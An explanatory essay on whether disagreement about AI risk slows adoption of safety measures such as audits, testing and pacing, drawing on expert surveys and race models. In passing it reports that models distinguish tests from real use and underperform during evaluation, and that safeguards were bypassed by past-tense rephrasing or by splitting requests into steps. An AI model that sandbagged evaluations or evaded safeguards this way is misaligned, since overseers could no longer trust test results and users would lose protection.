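# Whether disagreement about the need for AI safety measures limits their adoption

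## What does it mean to say that disagreement limits adoption?

An AI safety measure is a practice, technical safeguard or rule meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Most of the argument about such measures concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The possible harms include fraud, cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons and, at the extreme, the loss of human control over the systems. People who build, study and regulate these models disagree about how likely the worst harms are and which measures would prevent them. Many of the measures that some of them recommend remain voluntary, half-finished or untried.

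Even where people disagree about whether a safety measure is needed, companies and governments may leave it alone for other reasons. It may cost too much, a competitor may skip it and ship sooner, or no official may have the job of enforcing it. Disagreement is easy to confuse with these other reasons. TechTarget, a trade publication, gathered industry reactions to a survey in which 272 experts rated AI risks. Russell Twilligear, who heads AI research at a company that sells automated web content, said that regulators would react at once to such ratings in aviation or nuclear power, whereas "AI just isn't looked at as catastrophic". He also gave a different explanation, that "everyone knows there are big risks, but no one wants to slow down". Better evidence of the danger might change what people do if they don't believe in it, but changing the behavior of those who believe in it and race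 anyway would take something else.

### Who decides, and about what

AI companies make most of the decisions, since they choose what to test, whom to give access and when to release models. Legislatures can make a practice mandatory, as the European Union did with its AI Act and California did with SB 53, its law on frontier AI. Agencies write detailed rules, check compliance and sometimes test models themselves.

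The measures they argue over are mostly of six kinds. One is testing before release, which means probing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Testers may run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, or do red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Another is an outside audit, which goes further than testing because it examines the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous checking by a third party of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The auditor looks at how the company guards its data, how its staff use unreleased systems, and how it makes decisions about safety.

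Incident reporting means recording cases in which an AI system caused harm and sharing them with a regulator or other companies. Protection of model weights means guarding the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them has the model without the company's controls. Misuse filters block dangerous requests or answers while a model is in use, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Pacing, the most drastic of the six, means slowing frontier development so that testing and safeguards can keep up.

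Companies often combine several of these measures in a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The framework usually centers on an if-then commitment. For example, if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. The level of ability that triggers these safeguards is called a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

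### Promised, required, carried out

Adoption can mean that a company or government promises a measure, that a law requires it, or that somebody carries it out. Any of these can happen without the others, and people who say that AI companies "have adopted" or "have not adopted" something often mean different ones.

Outside audits are a good example at the end of 2026. In September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) signed an accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the findings. Deadlines were added in December. According to *White House says AI labs will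 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Six companies have promised audits, but Congress has not yet required any. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three pending bills that would create a regulator to oversee the evaluation of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of the bills would also allow limits on the pace of development. Laws already in force require less. According to Bengio and colleagues, SB 53 sets transparency requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU AI Act also contains safety duties, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice as a way of meeting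 them. The practices in the code are therefore somewhere between a promise and a legal requirement.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had carried out an earlier set of eight pledges, which companies began making in 2023. They broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, whereas counting promises alone would have given all 16 companies full marks. On protection of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. A company may protect its weights well without publishing how, and some of the signatories hardly develop models of their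 own.

Companies that adopt a measure can differ in how thoroughly they carry it out. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits, and the best current practice reaches the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the audited company, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### Three people who oppose the same law

Disagreement can also mean several things. People may dispute the severity of a harm (how likely or how bad it is), the necessity of a measure (whether anyone needs it, given some view of the harm), or its effectiveness (whether it would reduce the harm). For example, three people could each oppose a bill that requires every frontier developer to let outsiders test a model before release, each for a different one of these reasons.

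In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to doubt the danger, treating AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from past accidents, or a poker player works out odds from the rules of the game. There is no comparable record or precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a government needs more than a disputed belief to justify restricting what people do. If someone could reasonably doubt the belief, whoever proposes the restriction must offer reasons that the doubter could accept too.

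Other opponents accept the danger but think existing law is enough. Tort, contract and criminal law already apply to AI companies, and a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to test its systems even if the government doesn't require it. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect liability to be key to protecting victims. They consider it an open question whether liability can do this, because a victim may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the builder of the application, the business that deploys it and the user. This disagreement is largely about courts, so a person could change sides without learning anything new about what AI can do.

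The last of the three opponents doubts that the tests detect anything, and may be the most frightened. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the world. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed during evaluation. Researchers got past one kind of safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In another study, models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Someone persuaded by these findings might want pacing instead, or might fear that a passed test would falsely reassure people.

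A poll that asked only about support for the bill would record the same answer from all three people, even though evidence of serious harm might persuade the one who doubts the danger and would not persuade the one who doubts the tests. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sorts the premises behind opinions on AI risk more finely, into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On that scheme, disputes about severity would rest mostly on forecasts and causal beliefs, as did the podcast debates about existential risk that the paper analyses. Disputes about effectiveness are also causal, since they concern whether testing reduces harm. Disputes about necessity seem more mixed, because whether the bill is needed depends partly on how courts and markets behave and partly on how much remaining risk a person is willing to tolerate. New evidence can in principle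 settle the causal part of these disputes, but it cannot by itself settle how much risk is too much.

### Putting the claim in a form that could be false

Disagreement limits the adoption of a safety measure if a particular company or legislature would have taken the measure further by a given date had people disagreed less. The comparison assumes the same cost and the same competitive pressure. Taking a measure further could mean turning a promise into a law, or a law into a working practice. Even intense disagreement does not limit adoption if the measure would have stalled at the same point anyway.

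Less disagreement can make adoption less likely. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators think the danger is grave and 60 think it is slight. If the 40 change their minds, the disagreement is gone and so is any chance of a law. The claim worth testing is that adoption would increase if the doubters came to accept that the harm is serious, that existing arrangements do not cover it, and that the measure would help. Doubt can also limit adoption without any disagreement, since a lone executive who doubts the danger may hold back with nobody to argue with. Disagreement itself has a further effect only if, for instance, politicians who would otherwise act wait for the experts to agree.

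### What else could explain slow adoption

Cost is the most obvious alternative explanation for why a company doesn't adopt a safety measure. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so the company pays for a safeguard that mostly benefits others. Suppose an audit costs $10 million, and the directors believe it would prevent $40 million of expected harm, a tenth of which would fall on the company. The audit would save the company only $4 million, so they decline. They would still decline if they thought the harm was twice as large. They would pay if they put the harm above $100 million, or if they kept their original estimate and the price fell to $3 million. Cost and doubt can therefore hold a measure back together, and there may be no sensible way to determine how much each contributes. If cost matters more, cheap measures whose value is disputed should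 spread more widely than expensive ones whose value everyone accepts.

Competition can limit adoption because a developer that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Governments may reason the same way about other countries. If competition is the obstacle, companies will refuse a measure alone but accept it under a common rule that binds everyone, even if nobody's beliefs about the danger change. OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 fits this prediction. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment.

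That request is harder to reconcile with a crude theory of vested interest, in which AI companies fight all regulation because they would lose money or freedom. It still fits a subtler theory, since a large firm can gain from rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet. If vested interest explains the objections, they should cluster among those who stand to lose, and the objectors should find new arguments when somebody answers the old ones.

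Weak institutions could stall a measure that everyone wants and can afford. Bengio and colleagues note that AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Agencies may also lack the independence to act. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes how officials at the US government's AI safety center, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The same weakness occurs inside companies. Nine of the 35 developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) described agentic AI (systems that act with some autonomy) as too new for their organisations to have settled practices, resources or clear responsibility. One spoke of "zero resources available". These developers had little guidance on which risks to look for, but they did not dispute the need for safeguards. If weak institutions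 are the obstacle, adoption should rise when someone is given the responsibility, staff and authority to act, even if opinions don't change.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a researcher lists fifty safety measures and finds that the disputed ones are also the ones that companies and legislatures have not adopted. This finding would be compatible with every explanation above, because reluctance to adopt a measure can also cause disagreement about it. Costly measures attract objections. Hardly anyone writes against a published usage policy, which costs a company little. But a proposal to hold back a finished model for six months gives people with a stake in the release a strong reason to examine the case for danger and conclude that it is weak, and some of them will be sincere. The disagreement is then an effect of reluctance, and resolving the disagreement might leave the reluctance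 unchanged.

Both directions can operate in the same dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that an AI safety bill in California united self-interested companies with scholars and advocates for progress in opposition. In their experience, the scholars and advocates often objected mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority on the basis of unconvincing arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor sympathize with this second group and did not systematically measure its motives, but their account does make it hard to treat all the opposition as a pretext for avoiding costs.

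Slow adoption can also prolong a disagreement. Incident reports and outside audits produce much of the evidence that would show how dangerous the models are and which safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues say that the lack of reporting and monitoring makes it difficult to judge how well present practices reduce risk. A government that waits for the dispute to end before it requires reporting may be waiting for evidence that only the reporting would supply. Disagreement and inaction may also both arise because an issue is new, with neither causing the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the governance of AI agents a nascent field, in which developers and jurisdictions have converged less than on more established AI risks.

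Better evidence comes from situations where beliefs differ or change while costs stay roughly the same. Companies in the same market sometimes hold different views of the danger. Experimenters can describe the same policy to two groups and vary only what they tell each group about expert opinion. In older industries, scientists sometimes settled a question at a known date, and historians can check whether the safeguard followed. None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of beliefs. For example, a company that fears AI more may also have different customers and investors, and the price of a safeguard often falls as the science becomes clear.

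## How far do experts disagree about the danger, and about the remedies?

Experts disagree most about the worst outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. This survey prompted the industry comments in TechTarget. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

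Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Among the five risks they rated most severe, dangerous capabilities had the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%. This category covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves. The figure fell to about 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, and no risk fell below 5%.

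Individual opinions vary widely around these averages. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows only how uncertain the average is. About 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If most of them gave a rating, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can give a chance below zero, many experts probably gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones.

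Saeri and colleagues describe the same pattern. Experts' typical estimate of overall harm was close to "substantial", the middle level, but they disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed less about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases can partly guide estimates, than about dangerous capabilities, the concentration of power, and misalignment, which means AI systems acting against the goals or values of the people they are supposed to serve. Their priorities also differed. When asked to pick their three greatest concerns, only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and no risk was chosen more often.

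The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues call the disputes about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed, and the disputes about responsibility largely normative. For example, if AI agents from several companies interact and cause harm, more data would not settle whether the firm that rented out the computers should share the blame. That depends on how far along a supply chain one thinks liability should reach. Most experts still agreed that the main responsibility lies with the developers of general-purpose AI and with governments and other standard-setters.

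Saeri and colleagues don't classify disputes about severity as either empirical or about values. These disputes look empirical, since a catastrophe either happens by 2030 or doesn't, but there are no past cases to check the estimates against. A government that has to decide now may therefore find them as hard to resolve as disputes about values.

The averages may also be higher than experts in general would give. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and these participants rated their own specialties, where their concern may be greatest. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although one used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differing definitions. On the Delphi scale, a person who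 expects $100 billion of AI-enabled fraud and a person who fears human extinction could give the same answer.

### Is it a matter of not knowing the arguments?

Skeptics may disagree because they have never heard the arguments for concern. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. Of these, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.27 on that statement, people in industry 3.57 and AI safety researchers 1.57. The safety researchers were only about a tenth of the sample, and most came from the fellowship program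 in which Field did the research.

Another 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field points out that AI is advancing so quickly that survey results can become invalid within a few years, and this survey's results may become outdated especially quickly.

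Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the paper's results.) People who knew the concept were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Squaring the correlation shows that about 5% of the variation in opinion goes along with familiarity.

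The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the concept, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. But worry about AI could also lead people to read the research, rather than result from reading it. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages to read, three of which warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and opinions hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, since the reading took less than five minutes.

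A much longer exposure had a similar result. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes an exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, after an earlier forecasting tournament had revealed large gaps between subject experts and generalists. In it, 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the risk that AI poses to humanity over the next century worked together to find out why they disagreed. According to Koçak and colleagues, the worried and the unworried converged very little. They still had different causal models, forecasts and ideas of what intelligence and control are, and moral conflict was not the main problem.

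The participants had disagreed from the start, so they may have been harder to persuade than the average researcher. But they had far more chance to hear the other side than a legislator or company director is likely to get. If two months of structured argument did not resolve their disagreement, another report or hearing repeating the same arguments probably won't produce a consensus either.

Part of this dispute may be about timing. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed the economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the institute's studies. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some skeptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A skeptic like this could accept that the danger is serious and still deny that a law is needed this decade, which would be a disagreement more about necessity than severity.

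### Where the arguments part

Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. Some disagreements follow from others, so they separately counted the "root" disagreements that would remain if the rest were resolved. About 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, so the two sides mostly accepted each other's account of the current situation.

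For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures appearing along the way, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that an existential failure leaves no second chance. Field found a similar division among respondents, some of whose beliefs tended to go together, and describes two outlooks that see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent.

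The podcast study is a limited guide to expert opinion. One host chose the speakers, and the reasons they give in public may not be why they hold their views. Speakers also left many of their values unstated, so the language models had to infer more than 40% of the value judgments in the corpus and could have missed some conflicts. However, the models found that values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real human connection. This makes it less likely that the method is unable to detect disagreements over values.

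Some of the best evidence about these causes and forecasts would come from seeing whether a powerful system escapes control. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both wait for that evidence, but if Yampolskiy is right, a safety measure that depends on it would come too late.

### Agreement on what companies should do

Experts agree far more about safety measures than about the danger, at least in general terms. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from the spring of 2023 that asked 92 experts about 50 practices and got 51 replies. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that AI companies should follow a given practice, and 4.6% disagreed. Support reached 98% for risk assessments before release, outside audits of models, and red-teaming. The least popular practice, notifying rival companies before releasing a powerful model,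 still averaged slightly above neutral.

About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and they agreed with the list more than academics and people from civil society did. This counts against the idea that companies neglect these practices because their experts see no need for them. However, the survey provides little evidence about the views of the executives who set budgets and release dates. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. An expert can endorse "third-party audits" without deciding whether the auditor may see confidential records or delay a release.

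A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked more directly about effectiveness. It asked whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. Of the 303 experts approached, 76 took part. Depending on the harm, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it, and 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before release would. At least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible.

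Experts agree less about what should trigger a safeguard and what should happen next. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part in the autumn of 2024. Participants wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (an average of 1.56) and that authorities can enforce (1.46), and they rejected letting AI companies set them alone (−1.43).

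Participants were lukewarm about using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.50), and this statement was among those that divided them most. They were more willing to support a pause if a company had crossed a capability threshold and could not put adequate safeguards in place (0.83). On whether crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as a ban on deployment, the average was exactly zero. The main reason for hesitation was that methods of estimating risk are unreliable. Participants also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability (1.13). This shared doubt about effectiveness could delay a detailed rule even without disagreement between camps.

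Private-sector participants were less enthusiastic than the others about several proposals. Training compute, in the first row of the table, is the amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators can measure it fairly easily, but it is an imperfect guide to how dangerous the model is.

| Statement | Private sector | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
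| Set separate thresholds for models whose weights are openly available | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |

These gaps could reflect self-interest, since private firms would bear much of the burden. They could also reflect experience with how easily a developer can get around a compute threshold. The averages alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

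### What an endorsement is worth

Experts do seem to agree more about measures than about severity, but the surveys make the difference look larger than it is because they put different questions to different people. Respondents asked about severity give a probability, so the gap between 1% and 30% is visible. Those asked about a measure choose from a few grades of agreement, and someone who puts the danger at 1% may choose "strongly agree" just as someone who puts it at 30% does.

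Field's survey allows a rough comparison within one group. While 43% thought catastrophic risks overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The first two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want it investigated. But respondents who agreed that researchers should be "concerned" did not commit themselves to any action, and their agreement falls short of support for a particular rule.

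Uuk and colleagues told their experts to imagine that each measure was legally required, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator monitored them. This is a sensible way to isolate effectiveness, but it also removes most of the obstacles that might stop a measure in practice, because a legal requirement binds competitors too and a competent regulator makes up for weak institutions. They caution that agreeing a measure would work is different from supporting its adoption. Their sample also included few people who would have to carry out the measures. People from industry made up 17.2% of the experts they approached but only 7.9% of those who answered, or about six people.

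The same experts were also asked to pick the ten measures that would work best together. If they had picked ten of the 27 at random, each measure would have appeared on 37% of the lists. Outside audits appeared on almost two-thirds, a clear preference. Uuk and colleagues also name seven other priority measures, but a measure had to appear on only 40% of the lists to qualify, which is barely above chance. Most experts may think that many measures would help without agreeing on which to adopt first, and a legislature with time for only one or two bills needs agreement on priorities.

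None of the three surveys of measures asked experts how much money or delay a measure would be worth. The thresholds survey came closest, with a statement that companies should add safeguards against risks that are neither broadly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. Participants supported this (0.90), but people who agree on the rule can still disagree about what it requires. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 20% expects the safeguard to prevent $10 billion of harm and would insist on it. Someone who puts it at 0.1% expects it to prevent $50 million, a twentieth of the cost, and could use the same rule to reject it.

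## By what steps could disagreement keep a measure from being adopted?

The safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is a case of a simple decision rule. A company adopts a safety measure if

p × e × L > c

Here p is the company's estimate of the chance of harm, e is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, L is the loss the company itself would bear, and c is the cost of the measure. People who disagree about severity give different values of p or L, and those who disagree about effectiveness give different values of e.

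Suppose five companies accept the figures for this safeguard but put the chance of harm at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 20%. The safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 2%, since 2% × 0.5 × $100 billion is $1 billion, so three of the five adopt it. If a new method does the same job for $0.1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.2% and four adopt it. If the safeguard delays a release and the lost market share raises its cost to $4 billion, the threshold rises to 8% and only two adopt it.

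The companies' disagreement matters in all three cases because the break-even point lies between their lowest and highest estimates. Outside that range it has no effect. All five would buy the safeguard at $40 million, and none would at $11 billion. A low enough loss L can also put the break-even point above the range, and L is limited because a company bears only part of the harm and can't lose more than it is worth. If the company's own loss were $10 billion, p would have to be above 20% to justify spending $1 billion, and even the most worried of the five would decline.

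Agreement among the five companies would not always increase adoption. If they all shared their average estimate of 6.8%, all five would adopt the safeguard at $1 billion, but none would at $4 billion, a price two of them had been willing to pay.

Real companies seldom decide this way. Few directors trust any estimate of p, and those who trust none may just do what the law requires or what competitors do. The rule also treats each company separately, although the value of a measure often depends on who else adopts it. Guarding a model's weights protects the public less if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a rival.

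### One confident company is enough

Some measures work only if everyone accepts them. If companies agree to hold back a dangerous kind of model until outsiders have tested it, the public is protected only while every company able to build one keeps to the agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this, in which each member of a group can take a risky step alone, everyone wants what is best for all, and each relies on their own judgement. Suppose the step would do harm, and five independent actors each have a 20% chance of judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. With ten actors, it is 89%.

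The actors in this model aren't greedy, and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Their average estimate would usually be about right, but the most optimistic estimate determines what happens. One historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and only one of them had to think rabbits harmless for it to happen.

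In this case, disagreement matters apart from what people believe on average. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the step has a true value of −1 and each actor's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With five actors, the chance that somebody acts is about 58%. For the same average opinion, their formula would give 11% if the errors were half as large and 84% if they were twice as large.

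A careful actor can allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking how good the step looks assuming everyone else has decided against it. On one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an actor who is one of two should go ahead only if their estimate of the step's value is above 0.54, and one of four only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly think the curse affects every kind of agent. That is a fair correction, but the adjustment would be hard for an AI company, which would have to know roughly how many others were considering the same step, and treat the others' caution as evidence of danger when it might only mean that their models weren't ready.

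The assumption of independent errors probably fails for AI. Frontier companies hire from the same pool of researchers and run similar tests, so they are likely to make the same errors. If all five always made the same errors, the chance that any of them went ahead would fall to 20%, but then all five would go ahead together. The assumption of pure motives is also doubtful, since a company with a product to sell has a reason to find it safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, and adds that even those trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

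### Races in which nobody disagrees about the danger

Competitors can neglect safety even when they agree completely about the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability to give its score, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a precaution level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also feel enmity, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Each team lowers its precautions until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk.

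Two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both settle on a precaution level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams lowers their chance of disaster from 50% to zero. If their enmity stays at 1 but each team knows both capabilities, the chance rises to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes more risks.

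*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later version of the model, in which more information is less clearly harmful. Two states compete, and the one that performs better is more likely to win but not certain to. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. The race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. The paper's historical example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay, but the government didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

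The players in these two models may not know one another's capabilities, just as Einstein misjudged the Germans' progress, but that is their only uncertainty. They all know exactly how precautions affect the chance of disaster, so none of them needs to be persuaded. The models therefore show that safety measures can fail without any disagreement about severity, but they can't show how much such disagreement would add to the problem.

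Beliefs about the danger matter more in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose how fast to advance their AI while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing, which means holding their AI to the speed of safety research, because either would gain by racing whatever the other did. When the risk is high, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms could settle into either.

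In one example in this middle range, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races from the start, but 0.3396 if it slows until a rival that never stops racing catches up. So it races, although both firms would do better if they both paced. Secrecy makes pacing harder, since a firm that speeds up unseen can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, examines what happens when firms are unsure whether their rival is rational.

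Both firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know the true risk. Suppose instead that one thinks the risk is high and the other thinks it is low. The doubter would expect to gain by racing, whatever the worried firm did. The worried firm could slow down alone, but that would not remove the danger, which depends on whichever firm is further ahead. A single doubter could therefore end an arrangement that two worried firms would have kept. Even competitors that agree about the risk might choose differently. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each country has its own level of risk above which a pause is its best choice, and that level depends partly on the gap in capability between the countries.

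Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a possible catastrophe doesn't affect a company's decision to deploy AGI first. If the system is safe, the first company to deploy takes the prize and the second gets almost nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe, so that loss cancels out when a company decides whether to go first. Whether the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion, the company should deploy as soon as its expected prize exceeds its investment. Tan also argues that even a serious accident short of extinction would not slow such a race.

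The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one company holds back, the other will deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid the catastrophe if both slow down, so the size of the risk affects their decisions. Evidence about severity seems most likely to change what a company does when it expects others to hold back if it does.

Tan does allow for one kind of disagreement, over whose AI is safer. Suppose each of two companies believes its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, and both put the cost of a catastrophe at $10 trillion. Each then sees an extra $1 trillion of value in deploying first, because it believes its rival's launch would be more dangerous. If they came to think a catastrophe would cost twice as much, that extra value would double. Agreement that the danger is grave would therefore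 speed up the race, as long as each company thought its own system was safer. Tan's remedies, liability for unsafe deployment and a duty to share the winnings, change the companies' incentives without changing their beliefs.

Armstrong and colleagues and Tan both assume a race with a single finish line and an enormous prize. So far, though, AI companies have earned money from a long series of models, and a company that comes second one month may lead a few months later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the view that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

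### Whom a regulator has to convince

A regulator's decision depends partly on who has the burden of proof, and divided opinion helps the side that doesn't have it. Suppose an agency consults five experts, whose estimates are the same as the five companies', and treats a point as proved when four of them agree. The law requires a safeguard when the chance of harm is above 2%. Three of the experts think the chance is above 2%, and two think it is below. If the agency must prove that the chance is above 2%, it fails, and there is no safeguard. If the company must prove that the chance is below 2%, it fails too, and the safeguard stays. Developers in the United States don't need a federal regulator's approval to release a frontier model, so divided opinion there mostly favors release.

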